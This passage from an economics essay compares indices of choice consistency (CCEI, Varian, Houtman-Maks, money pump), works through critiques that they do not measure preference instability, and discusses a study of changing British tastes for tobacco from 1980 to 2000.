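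Crawford and Pless are right that this is a practical advantage of the inefficiency explanation. Economists used to choose a formula for utility, estimate its parameters, and check whether the estimates obeyed the restrictions that optimisation implies. When they did not, the consumer might have been choosing badly, or the economist might have chosen the wrong formula. The CCEI avoids this problem because it requires no formula for utility. It also compares each consumer only with their own purchases, so every consumer can have a completely different preference ranking, which matters when a researcher wants to compare thousands of households.

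But the advantage is smaller than the parallel with firms suggests. If the smoothie company's technology is stable, the company actually lost 2 euros on Friday. The shopper's 0.8 is only the best score that any stable ranking could achieve, and the calculation doesn't show that the shopper has that ranking.

### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Polisson and Quah, a CCEI of 0.8 means two things. Under some well-behaved utility function, the consumer could not have saved more than about 20% on any purchase while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, such a saving of about 20% or more was possible on at least one purchase. The figures are approximate because the index is a supremum, so the bounds can be brought arbitrarily close to 20% but may not equal it.

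The table shows how much the fruit shopper could have saved on each 10-euro purchase without losing any utility. The savings depend on the assumed ranking, so the table gives them for four different rankings.

| Utility function | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| min(2a + b, a + 2b) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cobb-Douglas, 80% on apples | 0 | 5.65 |
| Cobb-Douglas, 20% on apples | 5.65 | 0 |
| min(2a + b, 20(a + 2b) − 150) | 0 | 2.10 |

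The last function is continuous and rises with both fruits, although it looks peculiar. It gives Monday's bundle a utility of 10 and Friday's a utility of 8. On Monday a utility of 10 cost at least 10 euros, so Monday's purchase was perfectly efficient. On Friday a utility of 8 was available for 7.90 euros. Changing the constants can bring Friday's loss arbitrarily close to 2 euros while keeping Monday's at zero.

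Every row has a loss of at least 2 euros on one or both trips, as the second part of the definition requires. But the total loss over the two trips ranges from 2.10 to 5.65 euros out of 20. The common statement that a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 "wasted 20% of their income" matches only the first row.

In longer records the gap can be much wider. Suppose the shopper makes Monday's purchase 99 times, at Monday's prices, and Friday's purchase once. The CCEI is still 0.8. By the last function in the table, the shopper lost 2.10 euros out of 1,000, or about a fifth of one per cent. By the third, the shopper lost 5.65 euros on each of the 99 Monday purchases and wasted more than half the money. The 20% is therefore a floor for the share wasted on the worst purchase, but neither a floor nor a ceiling for the share of total spending wasted. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) similarly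 describes the CCEI as a percentage wasted in each period, aggregated by taking a supremum, and presents a measure based on total money alongside it.

The talk of waste goes back at least to Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), where the index "allows the consumer to 'waste'" a fraction of income at each observation. The next sentences describe the consumer as wasting a little or a lot, although being allowed to waste income is not the same as losing it. Crawford and Pless explain an efficiency coefficient of 0.95 by saying it is as if the consumer had thrown away 5% of the budget.

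Echenique objects that most empirical papers use this language without showing how a score of 0.8 leads to a 20% waste. He argues that to say someone wasted money, one has to name something they could have had for less. In his view it can't be utility, because no utility function is compatible with the choices. Perhaps it is the bundles themselves. In his example the consumer spends 2 in total. Buying both bundles at the second set of prices would have cost 1.8, which saves 10%. But the consumer could also have bought each bundle at the other's prices, for 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which saves 35%. Neither figure is 20%, and there is no more reason to call one the waste than the other.

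The arithmetic is right, but ruling out a utility function seems too quick. No utility function is compatible with the choices if the consumer also optimises perfectly. On the inefficiency explanation, the consumer has a stable utility function but optimises imperfectly, so they could have reached the same utility for less money. Echenique also writes that it would be wrong to speak of 20% waste even under the best-fitting utility function, since the consumer needs all their income to reach those utilities. But the fruit shopper didn't need all their income. Under min(2a + b, a + 2b), 8 euros would have bought the same utility on either day.

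Polisson and Quah reply to the critics that they see no difficulty in interpreting the index, whatever the other arguments for or against it. For a laboratory experiment, where the subject has no use for money saved, they interpret it in terms of the budget. A score of 0.8 means that, under any well-behaved utility function, there was at least one round in which the experimenter could have cut the budget by about 20% and the subject could still have reached the same utility.

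The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Echenique praises an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's note for its clarity and recommends that applied researchers adopt its exact wording. He rejects the shorter wording, and it is hard to disagree with him, because that wording omits that the 20% applies to one purchase, is a minimum, and depends on preferences having stayed the same.

Scores also have no natural cutoff between good and bad. Varian suggested 0.95 as a critical value, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", because economists are used to the 5% level in significance tests.

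### Which purchase was the mistake?

The smoothie company's output figures showed which day was inefficient. The utility functions in the table all fit the shopper's purchases, but they place the loss differently: all on Friday, all on Monday, or equally on both days. The CCEI applies one coefficient to all the purchases and doesn't determine which of these is right. Economists have proposed several other indices, and much of the difference between them is in how they divide the inefficiency among purchases.

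The Varian index gives each purchase its own efficiency coefficient. The economist looks for the coefficients that are closest to 1 overall while the record still passes e-GARP, then combines their shortfalls from 1 into one number. There are many ways to combine them (Chen, Lanier and Quah 2024, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*), such as taking the average. For the fruit shopper, setting both days to 0.8 gives an average shortfall of 0.2. But it is enough to lower either day to just under 0.8 and leave the other at 1, which brings the average down to about 0.1.

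In Echenique's example, lowering the efficiency of the second purchase to just under 0.8 breaks the circle, while breaking it at the first would mean going below 0.5. The Varian index looks for the smallest adjustment, so it assigns the inefficiency to the second purchase. But the smallest adjustment may not be the correct one. If the consumer really preferred the second bundle, the mistake was the first purchase, which wasted at least half the budget.

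Varian analysed the purchases of 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP. For each purchase, Varian first calculated how cheaply the patient could have bought a bundle that their other choices had revealed to be at least as good. For one patient this gave an efficiency of 97% in week 4, 70% in week 6 and 73% in week 7. He then looked for small adjustments that would remove the violations, and found that lowering week 4 alone to 97% was enough. So, depending on the method, the patient made either two large mistakes near the end or one trivial mistake in the middle. The patient's CCEI is 0.97, which matches the single trivial mistake.

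Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to discard the fewest purchases needed for the rest to satisfy GARP. For the fruit shopper, that means discarding one of the two purchases, and again either will do. With 99 Monday purchases and one Friday purchase, it means discarding Friday's. The index ignores the size of a mistake, and Varian complains that it discards a purchase that violates GARP by a cent as readily as one that violates it by half the budget.

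The money pump index, which Echenique introduced with SangMok Lee and Matthew Shum in 2011, doesn't assign the inefficiency to any single purchase. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader 2026) explains the index with a trader who exploits the inconsistency. On Monday the shopper paid 10 euros for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost 8, so the shopper was willing to pay at least 2 euros to have (4, 2) instead of (2, 4). On Friday the shopper was willing to pay at least 2 euros for the opposite exchange. A trader who supplied both exchanges could take 4 euros. The index is this amount divided by the shopper's total spending, or 4/20 = 0.2.

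| Index | Fruit shopper | Echenique's example |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian index (average shortfall) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Houtman-Maks index (purchases to discard) | 1 | 1 |
| Money pump index | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Only the money pump index distinguishes the two consumers. The other indices depend on the weakest link in the circle, or only on whether the circle exists, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Its value of 0.35 is the same 35% that Echenique found by exchanging the two bundles.

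The money pump also has the plainest meaning in euros, which is why Echenique recommends it. But interpreting it still requires choosing between the two explanations. Suppose a trader buys (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Friday for 8 euros each, and sells each to the shopper for 10 euros on the day the shopper wants it. If the fruit keeps, the trader earns 4 euros a week. If the shopper's tastes really do change between Monday and Friday, they get the fruit they wanted at the price they would have paid anyway, so the trader profits even though the shopper has made no mistake.

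Crawford and Pless chose the CCEI partly because the main alternatives are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time on large records. The money pump is hard to compute because a record usually contains many circles, and Echenique, Lee and Shum recommend taking the mean or median over all of them. A record of 25 purchases has more than a trillion possible circles of length ten. Crawford and Pless add that the other indices tend to agree closely with the CCEI in practice.

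Computational difficulty is a weaker reason to report only the CCEI than it was ten years ago. Kader estimates the mean by sampling sets of circles from which one can build all the others, and the calculation takes seconds on a supermarket data set with 396 inconsistent households. Kader also mentions recent methods that usually compute versions of the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices quickly.

### Violations with a perfect score

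A consumer can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Chen and colleagues give an example with the same prices as the fruit shopper's. On Monday, at prices (2, 1), a shopper buys (4, 4) for 12 euros, when (2, 5) would have cost 9. On Friday, at prices (1, 2), the shopper buys (2, 5) for 12 euros, when (4, 4) would also have cost 12. Monday's purchase shows that (4, 4) is strictly better, and Friday's shows that (2, 5) is at least as good, so the record violates GARP. But Friday's comparison holds only because the two costs are equal. At any efficiency below 1, even 0.999, that comparison no longer holds and there is no circle. The CCEI is the supremum of the efficiency values at which the record has no violation, so it is 1.

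Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies and found that violations of this sort made up most of the violations in three of them. They suggest designing experiments so that fewer arise. A researcher who reads a score of 1 as consistency, without running the GARP test, would miss all of these violations.

Chen and colleagues prove that no index can be both accurate and continuous. They call an index accurate if it gives a perfect score only to records that some well-behaved utility function fits, and continuous if a tiny change in the data never makes the score jump.

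The proof uses the same example. Suppose that on Monday the shopper had bought about 3 grams less of apples and 7 grams more of bananas, still for 12 euros. At Friday's prices this bundle would have cost 12.01 euros, just over budget, so Friday's purchase would no longer have conflicted with Monday's. The same is true for any smaller change in the same proportions, so there is a series of consistent records that come closer and closer to the inconsistent one. Each must get a perfect score. A continuous index must then give the inconsistent record a perfect score too, so no index can be both continuous and accurate.

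The CCEI and the Varian index miss some violations because they are continuous, while the Houtman-Maks and money pump indices are accurate and therefore jump when the data change slightly. In the example, a difference of a few grams of fruit raises the number of purchases to discard from zero to one and the money pump index from 0 to 3/24, or 0.125.

Chen and colleagues soften the result by showing that whenever the CCEI gives a perfect score to a record that violates GARP, an arbitrarily small change in the bundles would make the record consistent. Such a violation still involves some loss under any stable ranking, although no researcher can say how small it might be. If (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4), the shopper overpaid by 3 euros on Monday. If it is worse, then on Friday the shopper could have bought slightly less than (4, 4), which would have been at least as good as (2, 5), for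 slightly less than 12 euros. A shopper who repeated the two purchases every week would keep losing money.

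## A consumer who alternates between two sets of tastes

An economist who calculates a CCEI usually cannot tell whether the consumer's tastes changed. Echenique constructs an example in which the tastes are known. The consumer alternates between two Cobb-Douglas preferences and always buys the best affordable bundle according to the current one. Any inconsistency in the choices therefore comes from changing preferences, and the consumer wastes no money. When Echenique moves the two preferences further apart, the CCEI in this example rises, although it should fall if it measured how stable someone's preferences are.

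### Four goods and two preferences

Under the first preference, the consumer spends a share 1/2 + θ of the budget on good 1 and 1/2 − θ on good 2. Under the second, the same two shares go to goods 3 and 4. The number θ lies between 0 and 1/2. At 0 the consumer splits the budget evenly between two goods, and at 1/2 all of it goes to one good. (If the other two goods each got a small share δ instead of nothing, the results would change only slightly. Setting δ = 0 keeps the algebra short.)

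With a budget of 12 euros and prices chosen to give round numbers, the example looks like this:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period: prices | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| First period: budget shares | 1/2 + θ | 1/2 − θ | 0 | 0 |
| First period: bundle | 3 + 6θ | 2 − 4θ | 0 | 0 |
| Second period: prices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second period: budget shares | 0 | 0 | 1/2 + θ | 1/2 − θ |
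| Second period: bundle | 0 | 0 | 3 + 6θ | 2 − 4θ |

Like the fruit shopper, this consumer wants whatever is expensive at the time. At second-period prices, the first bundle would have cost (3 + 6θ) + (2 − 4θ) = 5 + 2θ euros. The second bundle would have cost the same at first-period prices. Both figures are well below 12, so the purchases violate GARP, and the circle breaks when the budgets shrink to 5 + 2θ. Therefore

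CCEI = (5 + 2θ)/12 = 5/12 + θ/6.

To measure how much the tastes change, Echenique compares the two sets of budget shares, squares the difference for each good and adds the squares. Two of the shares change by 1/2 + θ and the other two by 1/2 − θ, so the squared distance is

2(1/2 + θ)² + 2(1/2 − θ)² = 1 + 4θ².

| θ | Split between the two favoured goods | Squared distance | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
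| 0 | 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.417 |
| 1/8 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 1.06 | 0.438 |
| 1/4 | 75% and 25% | 1.25 | 0.458 |
| 3/8 | 87.5% and 12.5% | 1.56 | 0.479 |
| 1/2 | 100% and 0% | 2 | 0.5 |

All five consumers face the same prices and have the same budget. The squared distance doubles from the first row to the last, but the score improves.

The score improves because of how prices change between the periods. A euro's worth of good 1 bought in the first period would cost 50 cents in the second, and a euro's worth of good 2 would cost 33 cents. As θ rises, the consumer buys more of good 1 and less of good 2, so the cost of the bundle falls by less at the other period's prices. The CCEI depends on the size of that fall, whereas the distance between budget shares doesn't involve prices.

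### Other indices, other prices, other budgets

Echenique shows that the result doesn't depend on using one efficiency coefficient for both periods. Suppose the two periods have separate coefficients, e_1 and e_2. The record passes if either of them is below 5/12 + θ/6, or if both equal it. A higher θ raises this threshold, so the record still passes with any pair of coefficients that worked before. Polisson and Quah describe the CCEI, the Varian index and the Houtman-Maks index as different ways of combining a list of coefficients into one score. The consumer with less stable tastes cannot get a worse score under any such method, provided that higher coefficients count as more rational.

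The average shortfall in the Varian index, for example, falls from about 0.29 at θ = 0 to 0.25 at θ = 1/2. The Houtman-Maks index stays the same, because the economist always has to discard one of the two purchases. The money pump index, which Echenique recommends, does not use efficiency coefficients but has the same problem. It equals 7/12 − θ/6, which falls from 0.58 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 1/2, so the consumer with less stable tastes again appears more consistent.

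The result also holds under small changes in prices. At the other period's prices, a euro's worth of the good with the larger share costs a, and a euro's worth of the good with the smaller share costs b. The score is (a + b)/2 + θ(a − b), where a is 1/2 and b is 1/3 in this example. The score rises with θ as long as a stays above b. Larger price changes can reverse the result. If goods 1 and 2 swapped their first-period prices, and goods 3 and 4 their second-period prices, the score would be 5/12 − θ/6, which falls as tastes move further apart. The CCEI can therefore rise or fall as tastes become less stable. The robust case in which it rises is enough to show that it doesn't rank people by the stability of their preferences.

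Scores also depend on which budgets a consumer faces. Echenique mentions a case where one choice of budgets gives a CCEI of about 0.2 and another produces no violation. The same can happen with the four-good consumer. If the favoured goods cost 5 euros each and the others 1 euro, each bundle would cost a fifth as much at the other period's prices, and the CCEI would be 0.2 for every θ. If instead the two sets of prices in the table were swapped, the consumer would always want the cheap goods. With θ = 0, they would buy six units each of goods 1 and 2 in the first period, a bundle that would cost 30 euros in the second. The purchases would satisfy GARP and score 1, although the tastes had changed as much as before.

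If people faced different prices, a researcher therefore can't conclude from their different scores that the people themselves differ. Giving everyone the same budgets solves that problem, but it doesn't make the CCEI a measure of stability, since the five consumers in the table already had the same budgets.

### Two different quantities

All of this is consistent with the CCEI measuring cost inefficiency, which is all that Polisson and Quah claim for it. Suppose another consumer makes exactly the same purchases but has stable preferences, and ranks each bundle by the lower of its costs at the two sets of prices. Each purchase then has a utility of 5 + 2θ, which the consumer could have reached by spending only 5 + 2θ euros. This consumer loses 7 of the 12 euros in each period if θ is 0, and 6 euros if θ is 1/2. The score is correctly higher at θ = 1/2, because the consumer loses less money.

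Echenique's own consumer optimises perfectly, so the loss is zero at every θ. The score measures a loss only if preferences are stable, but this consumer's preferences change.

The amount of inefficiency needed to explain a record of choices can rise while the amount of preference change needed to explain it falls. Echenique objects to treating the CCEI as a general measure of rationality, and the example is convincing against that use. Calling a consumer with a score of 0.5 "more rational" than one with 0.417 assumes that irrationality means wasting money.

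### Alice and Bob

In Echenique's second example, Alice chooses by one preference in nine periods out of ten and by a second preference in the remaining period, while Bob alternates between the same two preferences. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, even though Alice seems to have more stable tastes.

The fruit shopper's two purchases are enough to reproduce this. Suppose Alice makes Monday's purchase nine times and Friday's once, while Bob makes each purchase five times, always at the original day's prices. Both records contain the circle that breaks at 0.8, and repeating a purchase doesn't create a worse circle.

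An index that counts observations does distinguish Alice from Bob. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) expresses the Houtman-Maks index as the largest share of purchases that can be kept without inconsistency, instead of the number to discard. No Monday purchase is consistent with a Friday purchase, so the largest consistent group contains only Monday purchases or only Friday purchases. That group has nine of the ten purchases for Alice and five for Bob.

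| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Houtman-Maks share | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Varian index (average shortfall) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Money pump index (mean over conflicting pairs) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Varian index also gives Alice and Bob different scores, because the economist only has to lower the coefficient on Alice's one unusual purchase, but has to lower the coefficients on five of Bob's. The version of the money pump in the last row comes from *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and averages over pairs of conflicting purchases. The loss is 4 euros out of 20 for every such pair, so Alice and Bob get the same score.

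The Houtman-Maks index isn't a general measure of instability either, because it ignores the size of a violation. It can show how often a second preference appears, but not how different that preference is. For example, the four-good consumer's index is 0.5 for every θ.

If an economist has some idea of when a shopper's tastes might change, the CCEI itself can help to detect the change. Chen, Liu and colleagues split the shopper's purchases into two groups, such as spring and autumn, and calculate the CCEI for each group and for all the purchases together. If the combined score is lower than both separate scores, no single utility function fits the two groups as well as each group's own function does. For Bob, splitting the purchases into odd and even periods gives two scores of 1 and a combined score of 0.8.

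A larger record tends to contain more violations anyway, so the researchers compare this drop with the average drop from splitting the same purchases at random. Of the 252 ways to divide Bob's ten purchases into a first and second group of five, only two completely separate his two sets of tastes. In the others, at least one group already scores 0.8, so there is no drop. His average drop from random splits is therefore below 0.002.

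Chen, Liu and colleagues applied this test to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China, using two years of monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. The average drop was 0.012 for the split between spring and autumn, compared with 0.009 for random splits. It was 0.033 for the split between discounted and full-price purchases, compared with 0.030 for random splits. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that preferences differed between these settings.

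The effects are small, and the researchers suggest that vegetables may be fresher in spring. If so, the shoppers' deeper tastes may have been the same all year, as with the mealy apple. The test also can't rule out inefficiency, because shoppers who make one kind of mistake with discounted food and another with full-price food would produce a similar drop.

### How far apart are two preferences?

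The claim that the four-good consumer's tastes become less stable depends on squaring the differences in budget shares. Adding the absolute differences instead gives 2(1/2 + θ) + 2(1/2 − θ) = 2 for every θ. Half of this total is the share of the budget that moves to other goods, so the consumer always moves the entire budget. By this measure, all five consumers' tastes are equally unstable, and as unstable as possible.

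The squared distance is larger when θ is 1/2 because squaring gives more weight to a few large changes than to several small ones. But someone who moves all their money from one good to another does not seem less stable than someone who moves it from two goods to two others. If the absolute differences are the better measure, Echenique's first example shows only that people whose tastes are equally unstable can have different scores.

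His stronger conclusion still holds, though, and two goods are enough to show it. With only apples and bananas, any increase in one share is an equal decrease in the other, so squared and absolute differences rank changes in the same way. The original fruit shopper's tastes change by 60 percentage points, and the CCEI is 0.8. Another shopper with the same prices and budgets, who spends 95% on apples on Monday and 25% on Friday, would buy (4.75, 0.5) and then (2.5, 3.75). Monday's bundle would have cost 5.75 euros on Friday, and Friday's would have cost 8.75 euros on Monday. The CCEI is the larger of these costs divided by the budget, or 0.875. The second shopper's CCEI is therefore higher, even though this shopper's tastes change by 70 percentage points.

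This version is less robust than Echenique's in one respect. The money pump index, which counts the savings on both days, ranks the two shoppers in the opposite order, with 0.2 for the first and 0.275 for the second.

Budget shares are also a convenient measure only because the preferences are Cobb-Douglas. For most other preferences, the shares vary with prices, and so does the distance between the two sets of shares.

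In *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2022) propose a measure of how much two preferences over a finite list of options differ, which doesn't need a formula for utility. They count the menus, out of all those someone could face, from which the choice would differ. Suppose a person ranks five options, and then the top two swap places. The person would choose differently from all eight menus that contain both. If the bottom two swap instead, the choice changes only on the menu consisting of those two. A traditional measure that counts reversals in the ranking treats the two changes as equally large. Nishimura and Ok consider it unreasonable to expect one distance to capture every way in which preferences can differ.

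Their calculation starts from complete rankings, which an economist who observes only a few purchases does not have. Seror (2025), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, works directly from purchases. Seror repeatedly draws samples of different consumers' purchases, sorts the consumers into groups whose combined purchases satisfy GARP, and records how often each pair ends up in the same group. But different ways of sorting give materially different frequencies for the same pair. Seror concludes that this frequency cannot be called the distance between two consumers, although the broad pattern across the population is stable. The same ambiguity would arise when comparing one person's preferences at two dates.

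### Instability as a model of irrational choice

More broadly, Echenique proposes treating unstable preferences as the general model of irrational choice. A consistent consumer acts on one preference, while an inconsistent consumer can be described as acting on different preferences at different times, whatever the cause, and is closer to rational the more alike those preferences are. This has an intuitive appeal that the CCEI lacks, because it accounts for each choice instead of only allowing for some unexplained waste. Chen, Lanier and Quah also find it natural to call a consumer more rational if their utility functions vary less, but note that "less" still needs a precise definition.

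For choices involving risk, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, do make it precise. They consider a person who weights the utility of each possible payoff by its probability. With two possible outcomes, the person's best choice satisfies

(μ_1 × u′(x_1)) / (μ_2 × u′(x_2)) = p_1 / p_2,

where μ is the probability of an outcome, u′(x) is the value of a little more money in that outcome, and p is the price of a euro to be paid if it occurs. When actual choices don't satisfy this equation for any single function u, the researchers calculate how much they would have to adjust one side to restore it. The size of the adjustment measures how far the person is from the theory.

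The adjustment has three equivalent interpretations. The person's utility may have changed from one choice to the next, their beliefs about the probabilities may have changed, or the prices in the data may differ from the ones they acted on. A number designed to measure unstable preferences can therefore also describe someone who has stable preferences but misread the prices.

This weakens the case for making unstable preferences the general model, and so does the fact that inefficiency, like instability, can explain any record of choices. Describing a misread price as a momentary change in preferences also hides that the person would have wanted to correct the mistake.

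Changing tastes are not necessarily irrational, as Rothbard argued. Bob may buy apples for packed lunches during the week and bananas for baking at the weekend. An economist who tested his weekday and weekend purchases separately would find both consistent.

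## British tobacco spending and the measurement of changing tastes

Between 1980 and 2000, British smokers cut their tobacco consumption. Over the same period, tobacco became more expensive compared with other goods, and many more people came to believe that smoking causes heart disease. Tastes plausibly changed, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to tastes and how much to the price.

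In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) start from the preference-change explanation. They assume that smokers always made the best choice available and calculate the smallest change in tastes that could account for what they bought.

### A changing taste for one good

In their model, the consumer's utility at observation t is

V(y) + α_t × (the amount of tobacco in y).

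The base utility function V never changes. The taste shift α_t is the extra utility that each unit of tobacco gives at observation t, compared with V. It is negative if the consumer likes tobacco less than V implies. Tastes for everything else stay the same.

Write z_t for the amount of tobacco in the purchase x_t. The model fits a record of purchases exactly when one can find numbers φ_t, α_t and positive λ_t such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

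φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t × p_t·(x_s − x_t) − α_t × (z_s − z_t),

and α_t is at most λ_t times the price of tobacco. As before, φ_t is a utility level and λ_t is the value of an extra euro. If every α_t is zero, these are the usual inequalities for stable preferences.

A fall in the taste for tobacco has the same effect in these inequalities as a rise in its price. The consumer acts as if they had the base tastes and faced a "virtual price" equal to the actual price minus α_t/λ_t. Adams and colleagues therefore compare an anti-smoking campaign to a tax. If the taste for tobacco falls far enough, the consumer would have to be paid to smoke as much as before.

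Suppose that only the fruit shopper's taste for apples changed between Monday and Friday. By Monday's tastes, (4, 2) is strictly better than (2, 4), so a shopper who still had those tastes on Friday would have bought (2, 4) only if (4, 2) cost more. With bananas at 2 euros and apples at a virtual price of r euros, (4, 2) costs 4r + 4 and (2, 4) costs 2r + 8, so (4, 2) costs more only if r is above 2. Apples actually cost 1 euro on Friday, so the shopper's willingness to pay for another kilo of apples must have fallen by more than 1 euro.

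This is a minimum, and the true change could be much larger. If Monday's tastes were Cobb-Douglas with 80% spent on apples, the shopper would have bought (2, 4) only if apples had cost 16 euros a kilo.

### Why one good is enough

Adams and colleagues prove that changing tastes for just one good can explain any finite record of purchases in which the consumer never buys the same amount of that good twice.

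The proof sets the virtual price of tobacco so high that a bundle with more tobacco always costs more, whatever else is in it. Each purchase is then revealed preferred only to purchases with less tobacco. The amount of tobacco falls at every step in a chain of such comparisons, so the chain can never return to where it started.

If the consumer buys the same amount of tobacco at two dates, a change in the taste for tobacco cannot affect how the consumer ranks those two purchases. The model can still explain the consumer's choices if, within each group of purchases with the same amount of tobacco, the other goods satisfy GARP. This condition matters for people who buy no tobacco at several dates.

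An economist who allows the taste for one good to change freely will therefore rarely find a record that contradicts the model. A contradiction is possible only if the consumer bought the same amount of that good more than once. Adams (2013), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, the doctoral thesis from which the paper grew, adds that changing tastes alone could explain any change in what people buy, and that purchases can give a lower limit on how much tastes changed but no upper limit. For this reason the tobacco study does not say what percentage of the fall came from price rather than tastes, and no study could do so from prices and purchases without stronger assumptions.

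### The smallest change

To find the lower limit, Adams and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared taste shifts, subject to the inequalities above. They set α to zero at the first observation, so the other shifts are changes from tastes at that date. They also fix φ and λ there, because otherwise the utility numbers would have no scale. This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve.

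Which change is smallest depends on the units. Suppose an extra euro is worth one unit of utility to the fruit shopper on Monday and λ units on Friday. The inequalities then require Friday's taste shift for apples to be −1 − λ or lower.

| Value of an extra euro on Friday (λ) | Smallest taste shift (utility per kilo) | Fall in willingness to pay (euros per kilo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 11.00 |
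| 1 | −2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −11 | 1.10 |

All three rows fit the same two purchases. In the middle row, for example, utility could be min(2a + b + 6, 3a + 2b) on Monday and min(2a + b + 6, 3a + 2b) − 2a on Friday.

The quadratic programme minimises the taste shift, so it selects the first row, although willingness to pay falls most there. An economist who wanted the smallest change in willingness to pay would choose the last row. Longer records usually restrict λ more tightly than two purchases do. Still, the changes in willingness to pay that Adams and colleagues report come from the solution with the smallest taste shifts, and smaller changes in willingness to pay might also fit the data.

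### Six groups of smokers

The data come from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of 7,000 randomly selected British households each year. Adams and colleagues used every second year from 1980 to 2000, partly to reduce the influence of habit. They chose people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, because fewer than 5% of smokers start after age 25. They divided this group into people who had left school by 15, the legal minimum leaving age at the time, and people who had stayed longer. The model has two goods: tobacco, and all other nondurable goods and services, such as food, fuel and bus fares.

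The survey interviewed different households each year, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead they followed positions within each education group. They call someone a light smoker if 55% of the group spent a smaller share of their budget on tobacco, a moderate smoker if 65% did, and a heavy smoker if 75% did. This method assumes that changes in price and taste never alter the order of people within an education group, which the researchers call "strong but not incredible". The assumption fails whenever a heavy smoker quits and a moderate smoker carries on, and the survey cannot show how often that happened.

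Rising incomes were another difficulty because a change in tastes can go undetected if spending grows too quickly, as in the example with a 20-euro budget on Friday. The researchers therefore estimated what each education group would have bought with a smaller budget, just enough to afford its previous bundle at the new prices. For the fruit shopper, this would be 8 euros on Friday. With 20% of that spent on apples, the shopper would buy (1.6, 3.2), which would have cost only 6.40 euros on Monday, so the conflict with Monday's purchase is visible again.

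The table shows the estimated share of these budgets that each group spent on tobacco.

| | Left school by 15: 1980 | Left school by 15: 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | Stayed longer: 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Because tobacco became more expensive, these shares understate the fall in smoking. Adams's thesis also estimates quantities, dividing the education groups at 16 instead of 15. The amount of tobacco that heavy smokers bought fell by about half in the less educated group and by more than three quarters in the more educated group.

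Six groups at 11 dates give 66 bundles. Adams and colleagues assumed that all the groups had the same base utility function so that they could compare the groups' taste shifts. They used the tastes of less educated heavy smokers in 1980 as the baseline. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the results might vary by chance.

The researchers conclude that the rise in price alone could not account for the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, willingness to pay for tobacco was significantly lower in the more educated groups. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not statistically significant. In several periods, less educated heavy smokers' willingness to pay did not differ significantly from what the 1980 tastes implied. They suggest that genetic differences in nicotine addiction may make heavy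 smokers' tastes more stable.

Surveys of beliefs fit this pattern. In 1984, 45.2% of more educated people and 39.8% of less educated people believed that smoking caused heart disease. By 1996 the figures were 83.3% and 72.4%, so the gap had roughly doubled. Adams and colleagues did not test whether these beliefs caused the change in tastes.

### How much the tobacco study shows

The conclusion about price seems too strong. With two goods, purchases can violate GARP only if the consumer bought more of a good when its relative price was higher, as the fruit shopper did. Someone who smokes less as tobacco gets more expensive never violates it, no matter how much they cut back. So if we looked only at 1980 and 2000, stable preferences could explain the fall in smoking.

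The need for taste shifts must therefore come from something else in the data. One possible source is periods when smoking increased. In the thesis, less educated heavy smokers bought about 11% more tobacco in 1986 than in 1984, even though its relative price was rising, but the margins of error are wide, so this may be chance. Another source is the base utility function that all six groups share, because a group that had always liked tobacco less than the baseline group would generally need a taste shift at every date, even if its own tastes never changed.

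The comparison between education groups is more informative because both faced the same prices. But the more educated group also spent more in total, and the thesis finds that people buy less tobacco as their total spending rises. When Adams compared taste shifts instead of willingness to pay, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Less educated people might have smoked as little as the others with more money. The differences became significant again in a model that restricts how λ can change, but that model assumes people plan their spending over their lifetime with perfect foresight.

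Drinking also complicates the comparison, since people who drink may want to smoke more. Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, leaving out light smokers. The difference between education groups was then significant only for moderate smokers who drank little. The paper's conclusion nevertheless repeats the result from the earlier thesis, a difference for everyone except heavy smokers who drank heavily.

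Tax changes may not isolate the effect of price, because attitudes may change at the same time. In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2019) point out that a new tax law can change more than the price. They report that the other influences on smoking they examine shift markedly around tax changes and often increase well before the tax takes effect. An economist who attributes the whole fall in smoking to the tax would then overestimate the effect of price.

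### Measuring change without choosing a good

Adams and colleagues had to decide in advance which good the change in tastes concerned. This is reasonable for tobacco, but less so for a basket of groceries. Echenique's proposal avoids this decision by finding a separate utility function for each purchase and making the functions as similar as possible.

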